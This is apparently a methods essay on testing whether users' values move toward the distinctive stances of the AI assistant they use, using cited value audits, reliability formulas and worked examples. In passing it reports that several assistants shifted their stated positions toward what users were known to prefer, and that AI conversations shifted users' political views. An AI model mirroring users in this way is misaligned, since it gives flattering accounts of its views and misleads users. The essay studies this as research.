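# Testing whether users' values move toward the particular positions of the AI assistant they use

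## What the test asks and the ideas it rests on

Many people now bring questions about work, relationships and politics to conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Researchers want to know whether regular use changes what people value. A difference in values between heavy and light users would not show that the assistant caused it, so a better test uses the differences between assistants. If an assistant influences its users, their values should move toward the positions that set it apart from its competitors.

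Suppose two people each use an AI assistant for an hour a day, one using assistant A and the other assistant B. A researcher asks both how a government should act when public safety conflicts with equal treatment, on a scale from 0 (equal treatment always comes first) to 10 (safety always comes first). Both answer 5. The researcher also asks each assistant the same question many times. A's answers average 8 and B's average 4, so the assistants lean opposite ways. A year later, the user of A answers 6.5 and the user of B answers 5.5.

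Both people moved toward safety, which took B's user away from B's own position. But a gap opened between them in the direction we would expect if the assistants had influenced them. On average the two rose by one point, which might reflect AI use in general or just a year of alarming news. A's user rose half a point more than that average, and B's user half a point less. With two people and one question, this is almost no evidence of influence, since anything might have happened to either of them in a year. The test looks for the same pattern across many users and many questions.

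Such splits do occur. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) forced eight AI models to choose between competing values. Four, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and a DeepSeek model, ranked universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) first. The other four, including Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Nano, ranked security first.

### Stances, value profiles and drift

An assistant's stance is the position it tends to express or favour on one question, though its answer can change with the wording. A value profile collects the stances or priorities of an assistant or a person across a fixed set of items. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the *Authority Stack* profile lists how often each of ten values won when the model had to choose. Universalism won 92.2% of the time, security 77.7% and power 5.3%.

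The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and many of the profiles of people come from his questionnaires. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used a 57-item version that covers nineteen narrower values. Schwartz defines a value as a goal that holds across situations and whose importance is relative to that of other values. Nearly everyone cares about both career and family, so a profile has to record which one a person puts first when they conflict.

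A stance measured on one question can't safely be assumed to hold on another. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) measured the preferences of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash in everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, and "benevolence and connection" ranked last of four values for all three. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) scored six models on Schwartz's ten values, and benevolence ranked first for four of them. The models and methods differ, so neither result refutes the other. But a researcher who wants to know whether users moved toward their assistant has to ask the users and the assistant the same questions.

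Value drift means lasting change in what a person values or favours. Rahman and colleagues separate a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually shifts over years, from the priorities active during one judgement. In their experiment, up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini shifted people's reported priorities toward personal interests, but the shift had shrunk to near zero by the next task, so it was not value drift. Lasting change does seem possible. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short talks with a chatbot that argued for a set moral direction changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks.

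The term does not imply any particular cause. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list shifts in users' opinions and goals among the possible effects of prolonged AI use, but also note that people's goals change over months anyway, with age and circumstances.

### Dose, and what a rising curve can mean

Dose is how much a person uses an assistant, and studies measure it in different ways. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, timed conversations and found an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with individuals ranging from about 1 minute to almost 28. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people to rate their use on a scale from 1 (never) to 8 (daily). *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults about time since first use, change in use over time, frequency, and length of a single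 session. Only frequency and change over time differed significantly between participants who were dependent on AI and those who were not. Ranking the same people by session length would have identified different heavy users.

Counting only part of the dose also causes problems. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* illustrates this with the 1950 data that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill used to link smoking with lung cancer, asking how the estimated risks would have changed if the two had counted only the cigarettes people smoked at work. For AI, the missing part may be a second assistant. About a third of the participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues had used assistants other than ChatGPT more than a few times a week. Someone who regularly uses two assistants may be influenced by both, and a record of only one would miss the other's influence.

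Ideally, a study would compare users with people who never use AI. As AI use spreads, such people become scarce, and those who remain are probably unusual in other ways. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when every employee in a workplace is exposed to the same hazard. *Study design* explains that comparing those employees with the general population is misleading, because people with jobs are healthier on average than people without them. It generally favors comparing workers who have more exposure with workers who have less.

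Television researchers used the same approach, which George Gerbner and four colleagues describe in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). A typical American home then had a television on for about seven hours a day, so the researchers divided each sample as evenly as they could into light, medium and heavy viewers. They compared the outlooks of light and heavy viewers within the same demographic group and called the difference the cultivation differential. If heavy viewers' picture of the world was closer to the one on television, the researchers interpreted the difference as television's contribution.

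However, a curve that rises with dose has a second explanation, because people are not assigned their dose. Gerbner and colleagues accept that people with certain dispositions and outlooks, or with fewer alternatives, rely on television more, so viewing is partly a result of the traits it might shape.

The ChatGPT trial shows that the problem can remain even in a randomised experiment. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different forms of the chatbot (text or one of two voice styles) and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who spent more time with it each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and someone who was becoming lonelier during those weeks might well have talked longer. Adjusting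 for starting levels does not rule this out, because it does not account for changes already under way. Loneliness and socialising are not values, but the same reasoning applies to values.

### The shared part and the distinctive part

Comparing users of different assistants avoids some of this. Whatever makes people use AI heavily should affect heavy users of A and heavy users of B alike. The two groups' values can still differ because the assistants differ, or because different kinds of people choose each one (selection, which a later section discusses).

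To use the difference, a researcher has to split each stance in two. One part is the average position of all the assistants in the comparison. The other is the distance between a particular assistant and that average, which is its distinctive stance. In symbols, s_kj is the stance of assistant k on item j, and m_j is the average stance on item j across the assistants compared. The distinctive stance is then

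d_kj = s_kj − m_j

and T_i is the dose of user i. In the opening case the average of 8 and 4 is 6, so A's distinctive stance is +2 and B's is −2.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* reports scores for six models on ten values. Under neutral prompts, the score for each value had the same sign in all six models. Each model scored above zero on security and benevolence, for example, and below zero on power and hedonism. Subtracting the six-model average from each model's scores leaves much smaller numbers.

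| Model | Security: score | Security: distance from average | Benevolence: score | Benevolence: distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 1.98 | +0.14 | 1.88 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.10 | +0.26 | 1.87 | −0.18 |
| Claude-4.5 | 1.46 | −0.38 | 2.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemini-3 | 1.75 | −0.09 | 1.99 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.89 | +0.05 | 2.36 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.85 | +0.01 | 2.02 | −0.03 |

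Benevolence is Claude-4.5's highest-scoring value, but it does little to set Claude-4.5 apart because the same is true of three of the other five assistants. Of the ten values, Claude-4.5 differs most from the average on security, where its score is positive but the lowest of the six. If Claude-4.5 influenced its users, the prediction is that they would end up placing less weight on security than users of the other assistants, even if everyone's concern for security increased.

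Some comparisons find larger differences between models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) put models in situations where two values conflict. Claude models more often favored ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. For some of the 26 groups of values studied, however, models from different companies did not differ clearly.

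Users' movement divides in the same way. Common drift is movement associated with AI use, regardless of which assistant a person uses. Directional match is users' movement toward the distinctive stances of their own assistant, beyond common drift. Movement that is equal among light and heavy users, such as a reaction to the news, is neither, which is one reason the test includes dose.

A small model makes the connection between the two splits explicit. Suppose that an assistant closes a fraction of the gap between its stance and its user's view, and that the fraction grows with use, so that it equals b × T_i for some constant b. For a user who starts at y, the pull is

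b × T_i × (s_kj − y) = b × T_i × (m_j − y) + b × T_i × d_kj

The first term on the right is the same for every user with that starting point and dose, and only the second term depends on the assistant. Suppose b × T_i is 0.25 in the opening case. A then pulls its user up by 0.75, and B pulls its user down by 0.25. If the news lifts both users by another 0.75, they finish at 6.5 and 5.5, as described. Comparing the two users recovers the 0.5 by which each differs from their average, but not the assistants' average upward pull of 0.25, because that is mixed in with the effect of the news.

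The test measures whether heavier users of an assistant move further toward the positions that set it apart from other assistants, beyond the movement that users of all assistants share. Its main limit is that it can detect only the assistant-specific part of any influence. If every assistant shifted its users' values equally in the same direction, the test would find nothing, even if the shift were large.

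Television research made the opposite choice. Gerbner and colleagues studied total viewing because they argued that programmes were so alike underneath that the common message mattered most. Their method can detect a shared influence but has trouble ruling out other explanations. The directional test cannot detect a shared influence, but its prediction follows from fewer rival explanations. One that remains is mirroring, in which an assistant adjusts what it expresses to suit the user, since this can also produce a resemblance.

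### Movement, cause and harm

Three questions need separate evidence: whether people's views moved, whether the assistant moved them, and whether the movement was bad. The experiment in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates these questions unusually well. It recorded 4,088 Americans' views on policy proposals before and after each person talked with one of six AI models.

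After participants discussed US political proposals with a model, their answers differed from their earlier ones by 0.94 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. This change alone does not show that the conversation had an effect, because people who answer a question twice seldom give the same number both times. The researchers therefore had a randomly chosen quarter of participants chat with the model about travel instead. Views shifted significantly more among those who had discussed the policies, and this difference justifies the claim that the discussion caused views to shift.

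To judge whether the influence was good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions experts and debates in small groups. Views after the AI conversations tended to shift in the same directions as views in earlier deliberative polls, and the researchers take this as a sign of broadly desirable influence. But opinions spread further apart after the AI conversations, whereas deliberation had brought them closer together, which is some evidence against that conclusion. A reader who rejects deliberative polls as a standard can reject the conclusion and still accept that the conversations changed people's views.

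The six models in that experiment also moved people in very similar ways. Comparison with a control group showed that the models influenced people, but a test based on differences between assistants would have had very little difference to detect.

The directional test addresses whether an assistant caused a change in its user's values, but only for the part of the influence specific to that assistant. It doesn't address whether the change is harmful. Suppose the test did establish that assistant A had moved its user from 5 to 6.5 on public safety. The score would be 6.5 whether the user had absorbed a prejudice or learned something true about crime. To judge whether the change was harmful, someone would have to look at what A told the user and whether it was accurate, and then decide what kinds of persuasion are acceptable from an assistant.

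## Measuring what each assistant stands for and where it differs from the others

Before studying any users, a researcher has to measure how the assistants differ. In the opening case this took one sentence, but with real products many questions are useless for the test. An assistant may decline to answer or change its answer when the question is reworded, or every assistant may give the same answer.

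### Choosing items and asking the questions

The first step is to choose items that both assistants and people can answer, which rules out much existing material. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, the eight models wrote their own dilemmas. Each prompt named two values, a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline, and told the model to invent a fitting case and choose an option. This avoids ready-made stories that happen to favor one option, but it leaves no fixed text to give users. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* used more than 300,000 invented user requests. One was for a paragraph, without caveats, assuring a company board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The reply shows how a model weighs instructions against candor, but a survey respondent could not answer such a request in a comparable way.

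*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) came closer. It presented Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that the user's parents oppose, and asked what the user should do. It then compared the advice with the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. The dilemmas still matched the survey questions only loosely. For example, it compared advice about the arranged marriage with people's attitudes to divorce, and a user could easily change their mind about one and not the other.

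Researchers should put their questions to the product that people use. An assistant consists of a model, the company's standing instructions to it (the system prompt), filters and other software. Researchers usually reach the model through an API, a connection meant for software developers, which may leave out some of these parts. Timoneda (2026) defines the object of study as the whole product in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, but reached GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 through APIs and ran three openly available models locally. Jeripity Venkata used APIs with no system prompt.

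None of these studies measured how much stances differ between the API and the app. But two systems with the same name can behave quite differently. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the public release of Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that had run on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the experimental version scored 0.97 for being wordier and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. These are differences of style, and they don't show that stances would differ as much.

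The reasoning setting can also change an assistant's scores. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that reasoning shifted the value scores by small amounts, most of all for hedonism and achievement. If most users leave a product on its default setting, the researcher should test it on that setting.

Asking a question once reveals little about an assistant's position. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh et al., 2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, each in three wordings. Every model reversed its stance on at least one issue, and Mistral-7B did so on eleven. The study then added a counterargument, gave arguments for both sides, turned the question around, or translated it. The stance held through all of these changes in 118 of the 216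 combinations of model and issue (55%), and in the rest it depended on how the question was asked.

The language of the question had a particularly strong effect. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, Alali and colleagues asked questions in both languages, and the stance reversed in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when they asked in Greek and with Türkiye when they asked in Turkish. Their explanation, which is plausible but which they did not test, is that text in each language tends to give that country's account of the dispute. For the directional test, researchers should therefore question the assistant in the language its users speak to it.

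Direct questions also miss much of what users see, since people more often ask for help with an essay or a quarrel than for an assistant's opinion. Timoneda cites an earlier audit in which most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. An assistant's direct answers can also differ from its other replies within one conversation. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which a user usually chatted about a topic for several turns before asking for the system's view. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a side in all 900 of its answers on whether abortion should be legal, so a researcher who used only the direct question would have recorded no stance. But earlier in those conversations, its replies to strongly liberal users had leaned toward legality, reaching 7.03 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

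Ordinary conversations would be the best source of items. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* drew its value pairs from a catalogue of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had extracted from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude. The catalogue shows which values come up in practice, but only for Claude, so it omits any value that Grok often expresses and Claude never does.

Refusals need to be recorded separately from stance scores. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if the system gives no view of its own, even when it sets out both sides at length. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, GPT-5.5 refused the abortion question 2% of the time and averaged 6.79. The other five systems refused it 98% to 100% of the time. If a researcher scored each of those five as 5, the midpoint, the average of the six would be about 5.3, so GPT-5.5 would get a distinctive stance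 of about +1.5 and the others about −0.3 each. The negative scores would indicate a lean toward restricting abortion, which none of the five had expressed.

It is better to leave those cells empty and report the refusal rate beside them. Constant refusals might also influence users, perhaps by leading them to think a question has no right answer, but a researcher would need a separate item to detect that. Refusal rates also vary by language. In a study that Timoneda cites, Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

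Finally, the record needs a date and an exact model version, because models from the same company can differ. Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases in the same family had different value profiles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* identified 9,245 scenarios in which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models of the same generation, scored at least three points apart on a seven-point scale. However, GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same side on all 24 issues in the test by Alali and colleagues, which suggests that a company can replace a model without changing its politics.

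Comparing averages can also miss a change between versions. Timoneda found that the average position on abortion stayed flat between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users. The company may well switch models during a year-long study of users, so the researcher has to repeat the measurement at each release.

### From answers to distinctive stances

The researcher measures an assistant's stance on an item by averaging its answers across wordings and tasks, counting only those that took a position. Alali and colleagues instead used a majority vote over their three wordings, which treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous answer, whereas an average distinguishes the two.

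The average across assistants depends on which ones are included. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* covered five Claude models, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI, so an average of the twelve would mostly describe two companies. It makes more sense to count each product once and to include only products that people in the study use. Changing which assistants are included can even change the sign of a distinctive stance, from above the average to below it or the reverse. The table shows how often two values won in the forced choices of the *Authority Stack* study, and how far those rates are from two different averages.

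| Model | Universalism: wins (%) | Distance from average of all eight models | Distance from average of these four | Security: wins (%) | Distance from average of all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.2 | +3.9 | +7.6 | 77.7 | −10.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 73.8 | −14.5 | −10.9 | 88.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | 86.6 | −1.7 | +2.0 | 89.8 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 86.0 | −2.3 | +1.4 | 97.0 | +8.6 |

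Gemini and GPT-5 Nano put slightly less weight on universalism than the average of all eight models, but slightly more than the average of the four in the table. The gap between any two models is the same whichever average is used, so a comparison of their users would not change. However, a statement such as "Gemini leans away from universalism" is meaningful only if the reader knows which models are in the average.

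Subtracting the average has a cost, because it removes what the assistants share and leaves most of the measurement error behind. Write x_kj for the measured stance of assistant k on item j, and e_kj for the error from wording, chance and scoring. Then

x_kj = m_j + d_kj + e_kj

where m_j is the shared part and d_kj the distinctive part. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences. Let V_m, V_d and V_e be the variances across items of the three parts, treating them as unrelated, and let K be the number of assistants. The reliability of the raw stances is

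(V_m + V_d) / (V_m + V_d + V_e)

and the reliability of the distinctive stances is

V_d / (V_d + V_e × (1 − 1/K))

Suppose that four assistants agree broadly on a varied set of items, so that V_m is 4, V_d is 0.25 and V_e is 0.5. The raw stances have a reliability of 4.25 / 4.75, or 0.89, which most researchers would accept. The distinctive stances have a reliability of 0.25 / 0.625, or 0.40. The raw figure is higher because the large differences between items make the error small by comparison. A simple regression of users' movement on these noisy distinctive stances would, on average, estimate the pull at 40% of its true size.

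Averaging each stance over six wordings with independent errors would cut V_e to a sixth of its value and raise the reliability of the distinctive stances to 0.80. Asking the same wording six times would help much less. In the *Authority Stack* study, models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time when given the same prompt again weeks later. Across five versions of the same type of dilemma, however, all five choices agreed only 57.4% to 69.2% of the time.

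The second range exaggerates the disagreement, because five choices have more chances to differ than two. If each version produced the model's usual choice nine times in ten, all five would agree in 59% of cases, and any two would agree in 82%. Still, 82% is well below the retest figures, so the version of the dilemma matters more than chance variation between runs. A simple check on the whole procedure is to split the wordings randomly in half, compute the distinctive stances from each half, and test whether the two sets of stances correlate across items.

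The last step is to keep only the items on which the assistants differ from each other by more than each one's answers vary across wordings. If A's answers range from 7 to 9 and B's from 3 to 5, the item stays. If both range from 2 to 10, the item is dropped even if their averages are 8 and 4, because another set of wordings could easily reverse the order. Among a hundred items, a few will show a wide gap by luck, and this rule will favor them. The researcher should therefore question the assistants again on the remaining items, with new wordings, and compute the distinctive stances from the second round alone.

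The test needs values on which each assistant answers steadily and the assistants differ from one another. When Zhang and colleagues put models under different kinds of pressure, such as economic hardship or a strict social hierarchy, scores for power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, while universalism and benevolence hardly moved. But benevolence ranked third for seven of the eight models in the *Authority Stack* study, so assistants may not differ much on it.

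### How far apart the assistants are

The largest reported differences come from *Stress-Testing Model Specs*. The twelve models it tested disagreed sharply on more than 70,000 of its scenarios. Even in value categories where models did not clearly differ by company, one model could express a value 4.5 times as often as another.

These figures probably overstate the differences an ordinary user would notice. The researchers counted values only in scenarios they had selected for high disagreement, and they had added versions of each request that favored one of the two values. The results show that assistants can differ a great deal, but they don't measure how often this happens.

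The *Authority Stack* study did not select dilemmas because models disagreed on them, but Grok 4.1 Fast still stood out. It was the only model to rank self-direction second or to have power among its top five values. In dilemmas about defense, Grok chose power 65.9% of the time, compared with 11.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok also ranked security first, but a ranking is a poor guide to what is distinctive about a model. The table shows that Grok chose security about as often as the average model and was unusual in how seldom it chose universalism.

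In the table, Claude stands out most for the low weight it puts on security, and GPT-5 Nano for the high weight it puts on it. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, the source of the six-model comparison in the previous section, also put Claude below average on security and both GPT models above average. The two studies used different methods and model versions, which makes their agreement more convincing than a high score within either one. A directional test could use this kind of difference. However, several of the *Authority Stack* models are small, fast versions, and people may mostly be using larger ones.

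Political stances distinguish assistants less than one might expect. In the study by Alali and colleagues, all nine models took the same side on eleven of the 24 issues (the paper's introduction gives eight, but its results list eleven). Three of the models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini, resemble popular assistants. These three agreed on 20 issues and did not differ firmly on any of the other four, which were children's right to decide for themselves, the role of religion in public life, Chinese rule in Tibet, and international intervention to protect human rights. On the first three of these, at least one of the models switched sides when the wording changed. On intervention, Gemini kept the same position in all three wordings but switched sides under three other ways of asking.

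Adding DeepSeek helps only on issues about China. DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five of these, and on the South China Sea all four models kept their positions however the researchers asked. The list of 24 issues therefore yields one on which the models differ consistently, and it only distinguishes DeepSeek from the other three. This filter is strict, and yes-or-no coding hides differences in strength that a scale from 0 to 10 might pick up. Even so, a researcher who plans to use a ready-made list of political questions should expect to discard most of them.

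Political differences between assistants look no easier to find in newer models. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems Timoneda tested gave firm answers regardless of who was asking, so they differed little. On abortion, where they might have differed, most declined to answer. Catalan independence was a more useful topic, because DeepSeek usually answered and Grok leaned toward Spanish unity, but Claude refused 96% of the time.

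Everyday questions may be a better source. Timoneda used pineapple on pizza as a harmless control topic, with 10 as the most favorable answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 nearly always answered, and they averaged 7.12, 5.48 and 7.77 when they had no information about the user's taste. A study of values would need more serious topics. A separate problem for the test is that all six systems moved toward the user's taste once they had that information.

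The advice study by Jeripity Venkata, which covered weightier everyday topics, found that all three models gave more individualist advice than local survey answers would predict. The difference was 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 and Claude differed from each other by only 0.017 standard deviations, while Gemini differed from each of them by about 0.32. The directional test works item by item, but these figures are averages over ten dilemmas, so two assistants with the same average could still give opposite advice on particular dilemmas.

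The gap between Claude and Gemini also depends on language. When a user named their country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice less individualist by 0.14 points and Gemini's more individualist by 0.14. Together these shifts change the gap by 0.28 points, about two-thirds of its average of 0.43. A researcher who questioned both assistants in English could badly misjudge the gap for someone who uses them in Hindi.

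Zhang and colleagues placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in one space of ten values. They concluded that models, especially the large commercial ones, form a narrow core outside the range of human groups, but their own figures suggest more variety. Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.61 from the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.51, so the two must be at least 0.9 apart. The average distance between people in the survey was 0.53. The GPT models are closer to one another, with distances from the human average between 0.95 and 1.14. So the models may be unlike people and still differ enough from one another for the test, at least when it includes models from different companies.

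### When the method creates the difference

Models from the same company can show very different values depending on the instrument. Zhang and colleagues, who used survey questions, list hedonism among GPT-5's three leading values. In the forced choices of the *Authority Stack* study, hedonism ranked last of ten values for GPT-5 Nano, and in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* all six models scored below zero on it. Differences between model versions may explain some of the gap, but the more likely reason is that a model can rate enjoying life as important and still choose other values over it whenever they conflict. Both results may therefore be accurate. A researcher who gives users a questionnaire and assistants a set of forced choices would then be comparing the values users endorse with the values assistants prioritize in a conflict.

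Scoring is another source of error. People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most audits use another AI model as a judge, and judges disagree. Jeripity Venkata's two judges gave individualism scores that correlated at only 0.575. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, three judges assessed whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant, and o3 marked 35.5%. Agreement among the judges was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

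Timoneda's two AI judges agreed much more closely, with stance scores that correlated at 0.923, perhaps because "legal in all cases" is a clearer endpoint than "individualist". But two AI judges can agree and still be wrong, and their scores correlated at only 0.74 with those of a human coder who checked 700 answers.

Some of these errors matter more than others for the directional test. Scoring every assistant half a point too high has no effect, because the researcher subtracts the average, but a judge that favors models from its own company distorts the measure of each assistant's distinctive stance. Findeis and colleagues checked for this favoritism when they used a Gemini judge to compare the style of Gemini, Claude and GPT models. They found some effect of the judge's family, but not enough to change their results. The same may not be true for opinions. Timoneda, whose judges were GPT-5.5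 and Claude Opus 4.8, recomputed the results with each judge alone, and the main findings held.

Written scoring rules can skew a result in the same way. On Catalan independence, Timoneda's rules count the answer that Spain should settle the matter within its constitution as leaning toward unity, not as neutral. There is a good case for that, but an assistant that often gives this answer would score as more or less distinctive under a different rule. It helps to settle such rules before collecting answers, as Timoneda did.

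### Deciding whether the test is worth running

Even a well-measured difference between assistants may be too small to use, and a researcher can check this before recruiting anyone. Claude and Gemini differ by 0.43 points on individualist advice, on a five-point scale. If each assistant moves its users a quarter of the way toward its own stance, as in the earlier example, their users would end up about 0.11 points apart. For Claude and GPT-5.4, the gap would be less than 0.01 points, which no realistic study could detect. In the opening case, by contrast, the two users ended a full point apart.

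The test is worth running if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Do at least two of the assistants in the study give a position on most of the items, without pressure from the person asking?
- Does the gap between them exceed the variation within each one, in the language and on the kind of task that users bring?
- Do two separate halves of the wordings, scored by judges from different companies, give similar distinctive stances?
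- Do the differences cover several unrelated subjects, so that the result doesn't rest on one topic such as China?
- Do they remain when the researcher leaves out the most unusual assistant, or does the study have enough users of that assistant to rely on it?
- Have they held across the versions that people will use during the study, or is there a plan to measure again after each release?
- Would a plausible pull, applied to gaps of this size, produce a difference between users that the study could detect?

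## Scoring whether users moved toward their own assistant

A researcher who knows each assistant's distinctive stances can score whether its users moved toward them. The calculation is simple, but several natural ways of doing it produce a match even when no assistant has influenced anyone. Psychologists and medical researchers have run into most of these problems before.

### The data and the model

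The researcher needs the same people to answer the same items at least twice, with a record of how much they used each assistant in between. If the researcher instead surveyed a fresh sample of A's users a year later, the average could shift without anyone changing their mind, because some people would have joined and others left. Dropout causes a milder version of the same problem. Miculka and Imhoff (2026), in *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, surveyed 249 couples about their political attitudes and values, but only 76 couples answered again two months later. People who put more weight on achievement and power were more likely to drop out, so the second sample's values would have differed from the first's even if nobody had changed.

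For user i and item j, write change_ij for the second answer minus the first, and k(i) for the assistant that user i uses. The model is

change_ij = a_j + b_j·T_i + δ·d_k(i)j + γ·T_i·d_k(i)j + error

a_j is the movement on item j that would have happened without any AI use, and b_j is the common drift on that item per unit of dose. Each item has its own a_j and b_j because the news or AI use may push one value up and another down.

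Estimating a_j and b_j separately requires people with different amounts of AI use. *Tailored to you* followed people through repeated sessions with a language model, and several effects grew with the number of sessions by similar amounts in every experimental group, as they would under common drift. But the number of sessions increased with time, so we can't tell from the growth alone how much belongs to b_j and how much to a_j. Light users are also getting harder to find. The same paper cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily.

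The last two terms before the error use d_k(i)j, the distinctive stance of the user's own assistant. A positive δ means that users moved toward that stance regardless of dose, so even people who hardly used A moved toward A's positions. Conversations with A can't easily explain that movement, but the kind of person who chooses A might. The main purpose of the test is to estimate γ, which measures how much the movement toward the assistant's stance increases with dose. In the earlier model of an assistant's pull, γ is the fraction of the gap that the assistant closes per unit of dose.

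### A worked example

Suppose a study has equal numbers of heavy users of two assistants, A and B, and uses four items, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Item | A's stance | B's stance | A's distinctive stance | Change, heavy users of A | Change, heavy users of B | Average change | A's users beyond the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | +10 | +5 | +3 | +4 | +1 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | −10 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
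| 3 | 60 | 60 | 0 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | −10 | 0 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

The last column is what remains of the movement of A's users after the researcher removes the average change. To get its slope on A's distinctive stances, the researcher multiplies each pair, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared stances:

(10 × 1 + (−10) × (−1) + 0 × 0 + (−10) × (−1)) / (10² + 10² + 0² + 10²) = 30 / 300 = 0.10

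Compared with heavy users in general, B's users moved as far as A's but in the opposite direction, which gives the same slope. For every 10 points an assistant differed from the average, its heavy users moved 1 point further in that direction than heavy users in general.

Suppose that light users, scored in the same way, have a slope of 0.04. If T_i is 0 for light users and 1 for heavy users, then δ is 0.04 and γ is 0.06, so only 0.06 of the heavy users' slope of 0.10 depends on dose. This split depends on how the researcher measures dose. If light users average half an hour a day and heavy users two hours, γ is 0.06 / 1.5, or 0.04 per hour of daily use, and δ is 0.02, the predicted slope for someone who never uses an assistant. This δ is an extrapolation, because nobody in the study has a dose of zero.

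A comparison of heavy and light users that ignored which assistant they used would have missed the match between users' changes and their own assistant's positions. Suppose the light users changed by an average of +2, 0, +2 and +1 on the four items. The researcher would report that heavy users rose 2 points more than light users on items 1 and 3, and no more on items 2 and 4. Item 3 would be a main finding, although A and B take the same position on it. Item 2 would appear to show no effect, although A's heavy users had fallen by a point and B's had risen by a point. The researcher would have found the same numbers if every heavy user had changed by the heavy users' average on each item and nobody had moved toward their own assistant.

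A result based only on how much people used AI is even harder to interpret when heavy users are unevenly split between assistants. If three-quarters of the heavy users had used A, their average change on item 2 would have been −0.5, and the researcher would have attributed part of A's effect to AI use in general.

### Why closeness to the assistant misleads

A more obvious approach is to measure how close users' answers are to their assistant's stances, before and after, but a smaller distance doesn't by itself show that the assistant influenced them. Suppose everyone in the example starts at 55 on all four items. Heavy users of B end at 58, 56, 59 and 57, and their total distance from B's stances falls from 30 points to 26. Their distance from the stances of A, which they have never used, also falls by 4 points, from 40 to 36.

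Heavy users of A moved 10 points closer to A, while heavy users of B moved 4 points closer to B. Yet both groups matched their own assistant's distinctive stances equally well, and that match accounted for only 3 points of the movement in each group. The rest came from the average change, which alone would have brought everyone 7 points closer to A and 1 point closer to B.

Psychologists met this problem when they studied how well people understand each other. In a typical study, a judge filled out a personality questionnaire as he thought another person had, and researchers treated the agreement between the two sets of answers as a measure of insight. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, split that agreement into four parts:

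- elevation: whether the judge uses the same region of the scale as people in general
- differential elevation: whether he can tell which people give high answers overall
- stereotype accuracy: whether he knows which items most people endorse
- differential accuracy: whether he can tell how a particular person departs from the usual answers

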